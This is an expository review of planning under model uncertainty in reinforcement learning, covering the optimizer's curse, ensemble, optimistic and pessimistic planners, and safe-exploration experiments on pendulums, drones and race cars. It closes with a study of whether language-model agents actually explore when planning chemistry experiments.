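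### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates. Suppose a planner scores *n* equally good plans, and each score is right on average, with an independent normal error of standard deviation *s*. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most favorable error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general formula for the average of the highest score.

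| Number of plans | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* |

The chosen plan can be overrated even if the plans aren't equally good. It scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best plan, whose error averages zero.

The effect is smaller when the plans' true values differ. With three plans whose true values are *s* apart, the average overrating is 0.54*s*, and if they are 2*s* apart it is 0.21*s*. (These are Smith and Winkler's corrected figures from 2007. Their 2006 paper gave 0.22*s* and 0.05*s* because of a mistake in the simulation.) Errors that all the plans share also matter less, since they don't change the ranking.

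If the plans really are equally good, the planner is disappointed but has lost nothing by its choice. The curse does damage when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others, because the search then favors plans the model knows little about. Suppose the true values of plans are spread around 0 with a standard deviation *t* of 5. Plan A scores 10 with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B scores 14 with an error of standard deviation 5. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the planner knew beforehand, which here means multiplying it by

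*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

Plan A's score falls to 9.6 and plan B's to 7, so the planner should choose A. A planner that averages each plan's value over a correct posterior makes this adjustment automatically. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. With a neural network, even *s* is unknown, and most of the remedies below are ways of estimating it.

### Small errors in long plans

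The model predicts each later step of a plan from its own earlier predictions, so errors build up. Suppose a temperature gap really stays the same from hour to hour (*a* = 1), but the model has *a* = 1.01. Its prediction of the gap in a room left alone is off by 1 per cent after one hour, 10 per cent after ten hours and 170 per cent after a hundred. The search also has more plans to choose from when plans are longer. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans.

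Predicted rewards also contain errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates these into the reward model's own one-step error and the error caused by giving it an imagined state that has drifted from the real one. A reward model that is accurate on real states can therefore predict the wrong rewards at the end of a long plan. Random errors do less harm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) shows that if the noise in the rewards averages zero, a standard method of training a policy still moves in the right direction on average, and more imagined runs reduce the scatter that the noise adds.

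*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its policy smoothly, such a reversal exists for every model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does, leaving aside cases where all policies are equally good. This is true even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists, though, and it could be tiny.

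To bound the size of reversals, the paper calculates a safe planning horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error the model makes in the probability of any set of next states. If the agent's effective horizon is at most

*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

no two policies can differ by more than ε in the model and by more than ε the other way in reality. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, *H* is 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps with the same tolerance requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far takes a model a hundred times as accurate. This is a worst-case figure, and many models will allow longer plans.

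### PILCO and PETS

The robot-control experiments in *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) helped persuade researchers to track uncertainty in learned models. PILCO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a normal distribution for each prediction. The distribution is wide where data are scarce. PILCO passes it through the plan step by step, so uncertainty accumulates, and adjusts its controller to lower the expected cost.

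In the main test, the controller had to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from a real cart. PILCO learned this from 17.5 seconds of experience, less than a tenth of what any earlier method had needed to learn the task from scratch. It also learned to balance a simulated unicycle in about 20 trials, and the resulting controller succeeded in about 93 per cent of 1,000 tests.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen then repeated the pendulum task in simulation, keeping the Gaussian process's average prediction but discarding its uncertainty. This version failed to learn. Its early data included no states near the upright position, so its predictions there were close to arbitrary, but the planner treated them as exact. Deisenroth and Rasmussen give no figures for the comparison, which covers one task.

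PILCO can understate uncertainty, as Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge. It treats the model's errors as independent from step to step, but a wrong model often errs in the same direction every time. Errors of 0.1 degrees an hour typically add up to about 1 degree over 100 hours if they are independent, but to 10 degrees if the same error repeats.

Its cost function also affects how it responds to uncertainty. The cost of ending at a distance *d* from the target is 1 − exp(−*d*²/*c*²), which is nearly flat far from the target. If a plan is certain to end at a distance of 3*c*, its expected cost is nearly 1. With a standard deviation of 2*c* around that predicted endpoint, the expected cost falls to about 0.88, because the plan might end near the target by chance. For a plan predicted to end exactly on target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.67. Minimizing expected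 cost therefore makes the planner avoid uncertainty near its target and prefer it far away. Choosing uncertain plans can produce useful data, but the planner does not include the value of learning in its choice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which model complicated movements better. Its method, PETS, trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicts a spread of outcomes to account for noise, and the differences between the networks reflect uncertainty from limited data. For each candidate plan, PETS simulates 20 runs divided among the networks and averages the rewards. It plans again after every action.

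"Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models" compared four kinds of model on four simulated control tasks. An ensemble of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of deterministic networks and a single deterministic network. On the half-cheetah running task, PETS, the paper's method for planning with the probabilistic ensemble, needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a world model. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner passed uncertainty from step to step.

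Representing noise thus helped at least as much as using several networks. A single probabilistic network is still not a safe substitute for an ensemble, because its predicted spread is meaningless far from the training data. Chua and colleagues found that the spread sometimes fell to zero or grew enormously there, so they had to limit it to the range seen in training.

PETS was also less sensitive to overly long plans. Its simulated runs drift apart over time, so the distant future has little effect on which plan scores best. Planners with a deterministic model lack this protection and did badly when they planned too far ahead.

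### When more search makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation directly by carrying out a planner's choices at successive stages of its search. The world models they tested predict compressed features of camera images instead of the images themselves. In each of 30 rounds, the planner drew 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, then drew the next batch around those.

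On a task called Wall, which requires moving through a door between two rooms, the share of problems solved peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted result kept improving. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, so more search doesn't always do harm.

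Keeping the actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. On Wall, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the share did not change, because ordinary actions can combine into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Replanning raised success on Cube slightly, from 64 to 70 per cent.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a planner that improves its plans by small adjustments. The error was the distance between where a simulated four-legged robot ended up and its next subgoal in a maze. The first 10 adjustments lowered the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments, the actual error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between the two had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

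They also used the model to rank sets of eight plans by predicted error. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.41 for action sequences recorded in the training data, but −0.03 for plans that the search had optimized. Smith and Winkler's case of equally good plans helps explain this, because once a search has found the real improvements, most of the remaining differences in score are errors. Having a second network propose 100 plans suited to the goal and using the world model to choose among them without any adjustments worked better, giving an error of 20.2.

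Agents that train a policy inside a world model face the same problem. According to *WoVR* (2026), robot policies trained on long imagined runs learn to pursue successes that exist only in the model's predictions. To counter this, *WoVR* starts some imagined runs near the critical moments of a task, especially where the current policy fails, so that errors build up over fewer steps.

### Averaging over an ensemble

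Let J*ₘ*(π) be the expected result of plan π if model *m* is true. A certainty-equivalent planner maximizes this for one model. A planner with an ensemble of *B* models can instead choose the plan that maximizes

(1/*B*) Σ J*ₘ*(π),

the average over all of them. This is cautious planning, with the ensemble in place of the full posterior. In the overheated room, two networks that disagreed about the unit's effect could lead it to use 4 notches of cooling instead of 20.

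The planner's caution depends on which models the ensemble includes. A small ensemble can represent common doubts but will usually miss rare disasters. In the gamble where the harmful model has a probability of 1 per cent, a planner that averages exactly over the posterior declines. If it uses five networks instead, and they are like five independent draws from the posterior, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them is the harmful model, and the planner then accepts. It would need about 300 networks for a 95 per cent chance of including the harmful model at least once.

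Averaging over several models also does not make the agent explore deliberately. PETS learns from the data its actions happen to produce, and Chua and colleagues left deliberate exploration to later work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes one extension, PEARL, which begins with a separate phase in which the agent visits the states where its predictions vary most. Such an agent has to distinguish disagreement between the networks from the noise that each network predicts, or it may keep returning to states where the outcomes are merely random.

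### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, which led the florist to advertise again, draws one model *m* from the posterior and chooses the plan that maximizes J*ₘ*(π). This restores a kind of probing, since the agent will sometimes act on models it considers unlikely.

Planning with a single randomly drawn model does not restore caution. With a best guess of 0.5 for the effect of a notch and a variance of 1, about 7 per cent of draws lie within 0.1 of zero, and each of those leads the agent to use more than 100 notches if there is no penalty for using power. The expected squared gap is infinite. In the gamble, the agent draws the benign model 99 times in 100 and accepts, so before an irreversible action it is about as reckless as a planner that uses the most probable model.

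The probing is also incomplete, because the agent never takes an action that is useful only for the information it provides. The robot that doesn't know whether the door is to its left or right would do best to stop and look. But looking wastes time under either model, so a robot that plans on one sampled model never does it. Klenske and Hennig point out more generally that posterior sampling and exploration bonuses don't account for how actions change later beliefs. They think this matters least when the agent can start again after each trial, and most when it has one continuous run and must avoid disaster.

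### Optimism

An optimistic planner chooses the plan with the best result under any plausible model:

max over π and *m* of J*ₘ*(π), with *m* in the plausible set.

Searching over all plausible models is difficult with neural networks. H-UCRL, which Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2020, makes it an ordinary planning problem by adding an imaginary control η between −1 and 1 for each part of the state:

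next state = average prediction + β × uncertainty × η.

The planner chooses η along with the action, as if it could decide where within the error bars the result will fall. The constant β sets their width.

In the room example, with a best guess of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and β = 2, the optimistic planner can assume that each notch changes the temperature by up to 2.5 degrees. If the penalty for using power is very small, it uses 4 notches and expects to close the whole 10-degree gap. The cautious planner also chooses 4, because it allows for the chance that the unit works badly. Optimism can therefore lead to a mild action, but it does so by assuming a strong effect, which gives no protection if the unit works badly.

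Optimism restores probing of actions that might turn out to be good, but it removes caution. The optimistic planner accepts the gamble as long as the benign model remains plausible, even if the harmful one is more probable. This is the most dangerous of these methods before an irreversible action, because it treats doubt about the result as a reason to act. The optimistic planner also wouldn't stop to look for the door, since its chosen model already specifies where the door is.

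### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Sometimes an agent must learn from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's, and can't try anything before it goes into use. Two methods from 2020 make the planner avoid what the records don't cover. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step and maximizes the expected sum of

*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, changes the model itself. Wherever the networks disagree by more than a threshold, it assumes that the action leads to a permanent state with a very low reward.

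These penalties counter the optimizer's curse by lowering the scores of the plans with the largest likely errors. If a familiar plan scores 10 with no estimated error and a new one scores 14 with an estimated error of 5, MOPO ranks the familiar plan higher when λ is 1 and the new one higher when λ is 0.5. A designer has to choose λ, and if it is too high, the agent will only repeat what is in the records.

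Both methods restore caution and discourage probing, because they penalize the actions from which the agent would learn most. Discouraging probing does no harm while the data are fixed, but an agent that kept the same rule after it began to collect its own data could stay ignorant indefinitely, like a pessimistic agent that is kept safe but learns little until a mentor shows it something new.

MOReL treats every sufficiently unfamiliar action as if it were fatal, which is a sensible default before an irreversible step. MOPO's penalty is the same size whether or not the agent can undo the action. Neither method prevents an action that all the networks predict is harmless.

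An agent can also use disagreement for both purposes. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) adds it to the reward as a bonus to encourage exploration, and discards imagined runs in which too many steps have unusually high disagreement. In a driving simulator, the agent covered 502 metres per run on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the system it was built on. Its total crash severity was higher, at 3,064 against 2,449 on the simulator's measure, but about the same per metre. The filter only removes unreliable predictions from training, so the car can still enter dangerous places.

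### Approximate Bayes-adaptive planning

Bayes-adaptive planning is the reinforcement learning name for treating the agent's belief as part of the state, as the exact dual controller does. If *p* is the present posterior and *p*′ the posterior after the next observation, the value of a situation is

V(*s*, *p*) = max over *a* of E[*r* + γV(*s*′, *p*′)],

where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. The expectation covers both noise and ignorance, so the rule includes caution, and *p*′ depends on the action, so it includes probing. It is the only method here that could tell the robot to stop and look.

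The exact solution is rarely computable, so the agent has to approximate it. BAMCP, a tree search that Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012, simulates many possible futures, drawing a model from the posterior for each one. The simulated agent doesn't know which model was drawn and must choose later actions from what it has observed, so the search can reveal that an early experiment is worthwhile. Klenske and Hennig instead extend Tse's method from the 1970s to Gaussian processes and small neural networks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that approximations to dual control generally lose at least one of caution, exploration and the future value of information.

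In the example where waiting is worth 5 and acting irreversibly is worth 2, an ideal planner of this kind would wait. An approximate planner may act instead. It undervalues waiting if its search ends before the news arrives, and if it samples models at random, it can also miss a rare danger. In 100 draws, a model with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing.

### When the models agree and are wrong

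Several of these methods rely on disagreement between networks as a sign of error. An exact identity shows how far that is justified. For any quantity the networks predict,

average squared error = squared error of the mean prediction + disagreement,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If the networks disagree, their average squared error must be at least that large. If they agree, the first term can still have any size.

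Suppose the agent has used the unit only at settings up to 5 notches, where each notch gives half a degree. The unit gives nothing extra beyond 10 notches. If five networks all extend the straight line in the data, they will all predict 10 degrees at 20 notches, but the unit will give only 5.

Disagreement between networks tends to track their error when the error comes from a gap in the data that each network fills differently. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 points sampled from a curve, with none from a stretch in the middle. The networks' predictions agreed near the data and tended to diverge farther from it. The curve had only one input and one output, so this is a much easier case than predicting a robot's camera images.

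Several models can agree and still be wrong if they all share the same bias. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no method could do better than chance. The standard approach, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to judge them, estimated a gain in employment of around 60 per cent. Refitting the model on many resamples of the data also produced large, stable estimated gains.

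Methods that prevent overfitting pull the estimates of every refitted model in similar directions. Training one model to choose decisions and another to evaluate them, on separate halves of the data, doesn't remove this shared bias. The problem is widespread. Of 53 papers in the journal *Management Science* that evaluated their decisions with a fitted model, 19 defended the results by arguing that they were stable.

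Mistakes in the training data have the same effect. Tian and colleagues traced the bad plans on Wall to position labels that didn't match the images. Five networks trained on those labels would probably have learned the same mistake. Warning signs based on the model's own predictions did little to identify failing plans. The distance from the predicted final state to the training data scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube at separating failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked normal. A planner that penalizes disagreement could similarly find plans on which all its networks share an error.

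Checking a plan against a different kind of prediction worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from the predicted states, the total movement that would produce them, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. Success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 per cent, close to the 82 per cent of a world model retrained on corrected labels. They recommend testing whether a planner needs such a repair by running it on about 50 problems and carrying out its plan after every round of search. This is easy in a simulator, but it isn't an option when a failed plan does permanent damage.

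### The methods compared

The table assumes that each method's set of models includes the true one, or something close to it.

| Method | Caution | Probing | Before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over an ensemble | Yes | No | Declines if the average result is bad, but a small ensemble may miss a rare danger, and the value of waiting is left out |
| Posterior sampling | No | Yes, by chance | Acts whenever the drawn model favors it |
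| Optimism (H-UCRL) | No | Yes, towards actions that might be good | Acts if any plausible model makes the action look best |
| Pessimism (MOPO, MOReL) | Yes | No, discourages it | Avoids unfamiliar actions, but not harmful ones that the networks agree are safe |
| Disagreement as both bonus and filter | In training only | Yes | May seek out the action because it is unfamiliar |
| Approximate Bayes-adaptive planning | Yes | Yes | Can wait or test first, if the search looks far enough ahead and includes the danger |

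## Safe exploration: what the experiments show

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track to reach a goal behind three tires. The car started with a careful driving policy from a simulator and improved with practice. Its reward roughly doubled, and its average collision penalty stayed within a set limit throughout training. The car needed caution to stay within the limit and exploration to improve on its starting policy.

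### What counts as safe

Researchers mean different things by safe learning. The strictest aim is that, with a stated high probability, the agent never does anything harmful during training. This requires looking ahead, because a car going too fast to brake before a wall is certain to crash, even while it is still on the road. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that stopping just before an unsafe state isn't enough, so every policy used in training must stay safe indefinitely.

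A weaker aim allows some harm but limits the expected amount in each training episode. The weakest aim applies only to the finished policy and allows any number of crashes during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many well-known algorithms meet only the weakest aim.

The usual way to state the task is as a constrained problem:

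maximize J*ᵣ*(π, *f*) subject to J*꜀*(π, *f*) ≤ *d*.

Here π is the agent's policy and *f* is how the world actually responds to the agent's actions. J*ᵣ* is the expected total reward in an episode, J*꜀* is the expected total cost, such as damage from collisions, and *d* is the limit on that cost. In safe exploration, every policy the agent tries has to satisfy the constraint, not just the final one, even though the agent doesn't know *f*.

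A limit on expected cost still allows rare disasters. If the limit *d* is 15, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 episodes and 1,000 in the other satisfies it, because the expected cost is only 10.

### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed SafeOpt, a method for tuning a setting by trial and error when even one bad trial is unacceptable. They tested it on movie recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to small drones.

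Suppose a drone's performance is 10 when its controller is set to 1.0. Performance below 4 risks a crash. If performance changes by at most 2 for each change of 0.1 in the setting, every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. The agent can then test 1.3. If performance there is 9, every setting up to 1.55 is also safe to test.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on performance at each setting. It works as follows:

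1. Start from at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Compute the confidence bounds from all the results so far.
3. Treat a setting as safe only if its lower bound is above the threshold.
4. Among the safe settings, keep those that might be the best and those whose results might show that further settings are safe.
5. Test the one with the most uncertain performance, then return to step 2.

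Step 3 makes the agent cautious, and step 5 makes it probe. The agent therefore counts uncertainty against a setting until it knows the setting is safe, and in the setting's favor afterwards. The optimistic planners described earlier favor uncertainty everywhere, while MOPO and MOReL steer away from it.

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt converges to the best setting an agent can reach safely. If the drone would crash at settings between 1.6 and 1.8, the agent never gets past them, even if the best setting is 2.5. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how fast performance changes. If performance can really fall by 3 for each 0.1, the test at 1.3 could give a performance of 1 and crash the drone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most methods of this kind because such assumptions add a critical parameter.

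*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that SafeOpt is for problems in which one choice doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next. Each test flight, for example, starts afresh.

### Exploring only where the agent can recover

In most control problems, an action also changes which states the agent can reach later. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to these problems. The agent explores only where it knows how to get back to its target.

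They use a Lyapunov function *v*, which is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If a policy lowers *v* at every step from every state where *v* is at most *c*, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually reaches the target.

The agent doesn't know exactly where an action will lead, so it can't know the next height exactly either. For state *x* and action *u*, it computes the interval

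*v*(μ(*x*, *u*)) ± *L*βσ(*x*, *u*).

Here μ is the predicted next state, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, *L* is a limit on how fast *v* changes between states, and β sets how much confidence the agent requires. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Find a policy and the largest *c* for which the upper end of the interval is always below the present height. The agent checks this on a grid of states and adds a margin for the states in between.
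2. List the actions whose upper end is at most *c*. They may move the system uphill, but not out of the region.
3. Take the listed action with the widest interval, using the policy to get to the right state beforehand and to return afterwards.
4. Update the model with the result.

Suppose *c* is 10 and the present height is 6. Actions with predicted heights of 8 ± 1 and 7 ± 2 are both safe. The agent prefers the second because its result is less certain. It rejects an action with a predicted height of 9 ± 3, which would teach it more but might take the system to 12, from which the system may be unable to return.

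Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no exploratory action at any point in training takes the system out of the region from which it can recover. They also proved that the agent eventually explores at least as much as one that starts from the same safe set and already knows, to within a chosen accuracy, what happens there. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and the agent sees its full state. Someone must also supply a Lyapunov function, a starting policy that works near the target, and limits on how far the real system departs from the initial model. The exploration result further assumes that the agent can reach any state it wants to test within the recoverable region.

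They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it falling once it tilts past a certain angle. The initial model's mass was too low, and it left out friction. After 50 measurements the agent had learned to control the pendulum much better, and from a wider range of positions, without ever letting it fall. They set β to 2 because the value required by the proof made learning slow. With that setting, the bound holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once. The test compared the final policy with the policy for the initial model, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the same method had ignored σ.

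In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) protect the agent's ability to recover by requiring every plan to end in a set of states from which a safe action is certain to be available. The agent plans a few steps at a time. They tested this on a simulated pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

### The race-car methods

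A real car has too many variables for a grid of states. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, instead uses an ensemble of neural networks, along with the careful policy that the car starts with. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to the cost it predicts if the car takes that action and then follows the careful policy. The prediction includes a penalty for disagreement between the networks. If the total reaches the limit, the car switches to the careful policy for the rest of the episode.

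Suppose the limit is 15, the car has already used 6, and the networks predict it will use 5 more. If the penalty for disagreement is 3, the total is 14 and the car goes ahead. If the penalty is 5, the total is 16 and the car switches.

SOOPER trains its main policy inside the learned model and encourages exploration with a bonus for going where the networks' predictions disagree. An imagined run ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the careful policy, and the agent then receives a deliberately low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid situations that would force it to switch.

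Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with starting policies trained on slightly wrong physics. SOOPER kept within the cost limit on all five, and its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any other method that also kept within the limit. They judged each policy by its average cost over 128 runs, so single runs could still exceed the limit.

Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, draws several possible models of the world and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them:

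J*꜀*(π, *f*ₘ) ≤ *d* − Δ for every sampled model *f*ₘ,

where Δ is a safety margin. The policy must also be informative enough. The agent adds up its model's uncertainty along the path it expects to take, and the total must reach a minimum. Among the policies that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the highest reward under its average model. The agent is therefore certainty-equivalent about reward but cautious about harm, and it probes only when the most rewarding policy would teach it too little.

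The requirement to explore changes nothing when the most rewarding policy is already informative, as happened in the first episode of a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum. SBSRL found a good policy sooner than the method from *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which spends its first few episodes exploring without regard to reward.

Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on a real race car, using five networks and 75 training episodes, and repeated the experiment three times. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit, which was loose enough to allow light contact with the tires.

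### The same method with and without pessimism

*ActSafe* and the SBSRL paper each also test a version of their method with a less pessimistic safety check. These tests are the most direct evidence of what ignoring uncertainty does during training.

| Experiment | Less pessimistic check | Pessimistic check |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | One average model: unsafe during training | No safety cost during training, but a lower final reward |
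| Vignola and colleagues, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | One average model: violations on both tasks | Within the limit in every episode, with nearly optimal reward |
| Vignola and colleagues, five simulated robot tasks | Average of five cost predictions: less consistently safe, with similar reward | Within the limit in all 25 runs of each task |
| Vignola and colleagues, real race car | Average of five cost predictions: higher collision costs | Within the limit throughout training, with a better reward than the starting policy |

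In As and colleagues' experiments with one average model, the agent checked safety against a point estimate, which caused violations that the pessimistic version avoided. Unlike a plain certainty-equivalent planner, this agent also sought out states where its model was uncertain. Exploring without caution is probably more dangerous than neither exploring nor being cautious, since a planner that only pursued reward might have stayed closer to familiar states.

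In Vignola and colleagues' version of this test, both agents used the average model to choose the most rewarding policy, so at first they differed only in their safety check. After the first episode, they also had different data because they had acted differently. A stricter cost limit might have kept the average-model agent safe too, even without a measure of its uncertainty.

The tests with five networks instead show the benefit of planning for the worst of the five models over planning for their average. Averaging the networks' cost predictions already takes some account of uncertainty, as the cautious planner in earlier sections does. If four networks predict a cost of 5 for a maneuver and one predicts 40, the average is 12, so an agent that uses the average and has a limit of 15 accepts the maneuver. The pessimistic agent refuses it because one prediction is above the limit. Neither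 race-car study tested a planner with a single best-guess model on the real car.

Pessimism didn't prevent every violation. Vignola and colleagues tried three ways of drawing 30 models in the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. Two methods led to no violations. With the third, one of the five cart-pole runs exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. The final rewards were similar for all three.

As and colleagues found that the agent violated safety when it lost its caution. They also tested what happens when it stops exploring on purpose, using three simulated navigation tasks changed so that the agent received no reward for getting closer to its goal. ActSafe was much better at finding rewards than a version that pursued only reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once, on one of the tasks.

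### What the benchmarks measure

Many of the simulated tasks come from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor. In a typical task, a small robot must reach a goal among fragile vases and marked danger zones, all in new positions each time. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches a vase, and the same for a step in which a vase is moving too fast or the robot is inside a danger zone. The zones don't damage or stop the robot, so it can drive through one and still reach the goal.

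Many of these tasks also have a version in which the agent sees only camera images. On such tasks, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with two earlier methods that also learn a world model, LAMBDA (2022) and a planner from *SafeDreamer* (2023). Over ten repetitions, ActSafe had much lower safety costs during training than LAMBDA and slightly lower final reward. The SafeDreamer planner generally had higher costs and lower reward than both. This may be partly because the robot in *SafeDreamer*'s own tests had a rear camera view as well as a front one, while As and colleagues used the older Safety Gym setup.

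These results leave out the start of training, when every agent had 200,000 steps to collect data with no penalty for unsafe behavior. Those steps made up less than 5 per cent of the data, and As and colleagues argue that an agent could take them under supervision. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them had the same allowance. But the low costs were measured after the agent had already had a chance to make mistakes, and a physical robot might not survive 200,000 unsupervised steps.

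Another benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), lets researchers disturb a robot's controls and measurements or change its mass. This makes it easier to test whether a method stays safe when its model is wrong.

### What the agents need beforehand

As the two-door example showed, an agent can't learn safely in every environment without outside knowledge, so all of these methods start with some. SafeOpt starts with a safe setting, and SOOPER starts with a whole policy, which is a careful one. SOOPER's safety proof assumes that this careful policy incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy from every state, including states that only the exploring policy would visit. For one race-car experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the careful policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

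Exploration also depended heavily on the starting policy. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER still learned the task when its main policy began as a copy of the careful one. When it used the careful policy only as a fallback and learned everything else from scratch, it failed to master the task within 200 episodes.

The confidence bounds are another weak point, because the experiments rarely meet the conditions of the proofs. For SBSRL to be safe with probability close to 1 − δ, at least one sampled model must be close to the real world. Vignola and colleagues show that this takes at most about

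*M* = ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−*n*(*B*²/2 + φ)))

samples. Here *n* is the number of variables in the state, *B* limits how far the real world can differ from the initial model, and e^(−φ) is the probability that a randomly drawn model stays within a chosen distance of the initial one. With *n* = 2, *B* = 2, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3.6 million samples. The experiments used 30, and five networks for the car. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the good results then rest on the tests and not on the proof. Vignola and colleagues say that the version with neural networks has no formal guarantee.

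When Wendl and colleagues increased the penalty for disagreement, their agent kept within the limit more reliably on a simulated cart-pole but earned somewhat less reward. As with MOPO, a designer has to choose the size of the penalty.

A cautious agent may also never find the best policy. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies that the agent can reach through a series of small, safe changes. If the agent can't gradually move from careful driving to a fast racing line without using policies that crash, it will keep driving carefully. Collecting more data won't help, because the agent would have to crash to get the data it needs.

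Almost all of these methods also learn in episodes, with the agent reset to the start after each one. Both 2026 race-car papers list learning without such resets as an open problem. A car that hits a tire can try again in the next episode, so the tests show how well an agent limits damage that others can repair, but not how it acts when a single mistake would permanently end its learning.

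## Do language-model agents act as if certain?

The race cars had explicit world models, so researchers could change how a car handled uncertainty and compare the results. An agent built from a language model usually has no separate predictor to inspect or alter. It can state its confidence, but its choices may not match what it states. Researchers therefore observe whether the agent tries options it knows little about, checks its assumptions, asks for help, and holds back before a step it can't undo.

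### Stated and actual exploration

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to plan chemistry and biology experiments. One of the seven tasks was to find the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed five combinations and then received their results from a published dataset.

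The comparison was with several statistical methods. The greedy method fits a model to the results so far and picks the combinations with the highest predicted average, so it is a certainty-equivalent planner. Other methods favor combinations whose results are uncertain. The crudest, directed evolution, changes one component of the best combination found so far.

The language models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. But their proposals stayed closer to what they had already tried than those of any statistical method except directed evolution. They explored less than the certainty-equivalent planner. Traces that expressed a stronger intention to explore were not associated with newer or rarer combinations. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures.

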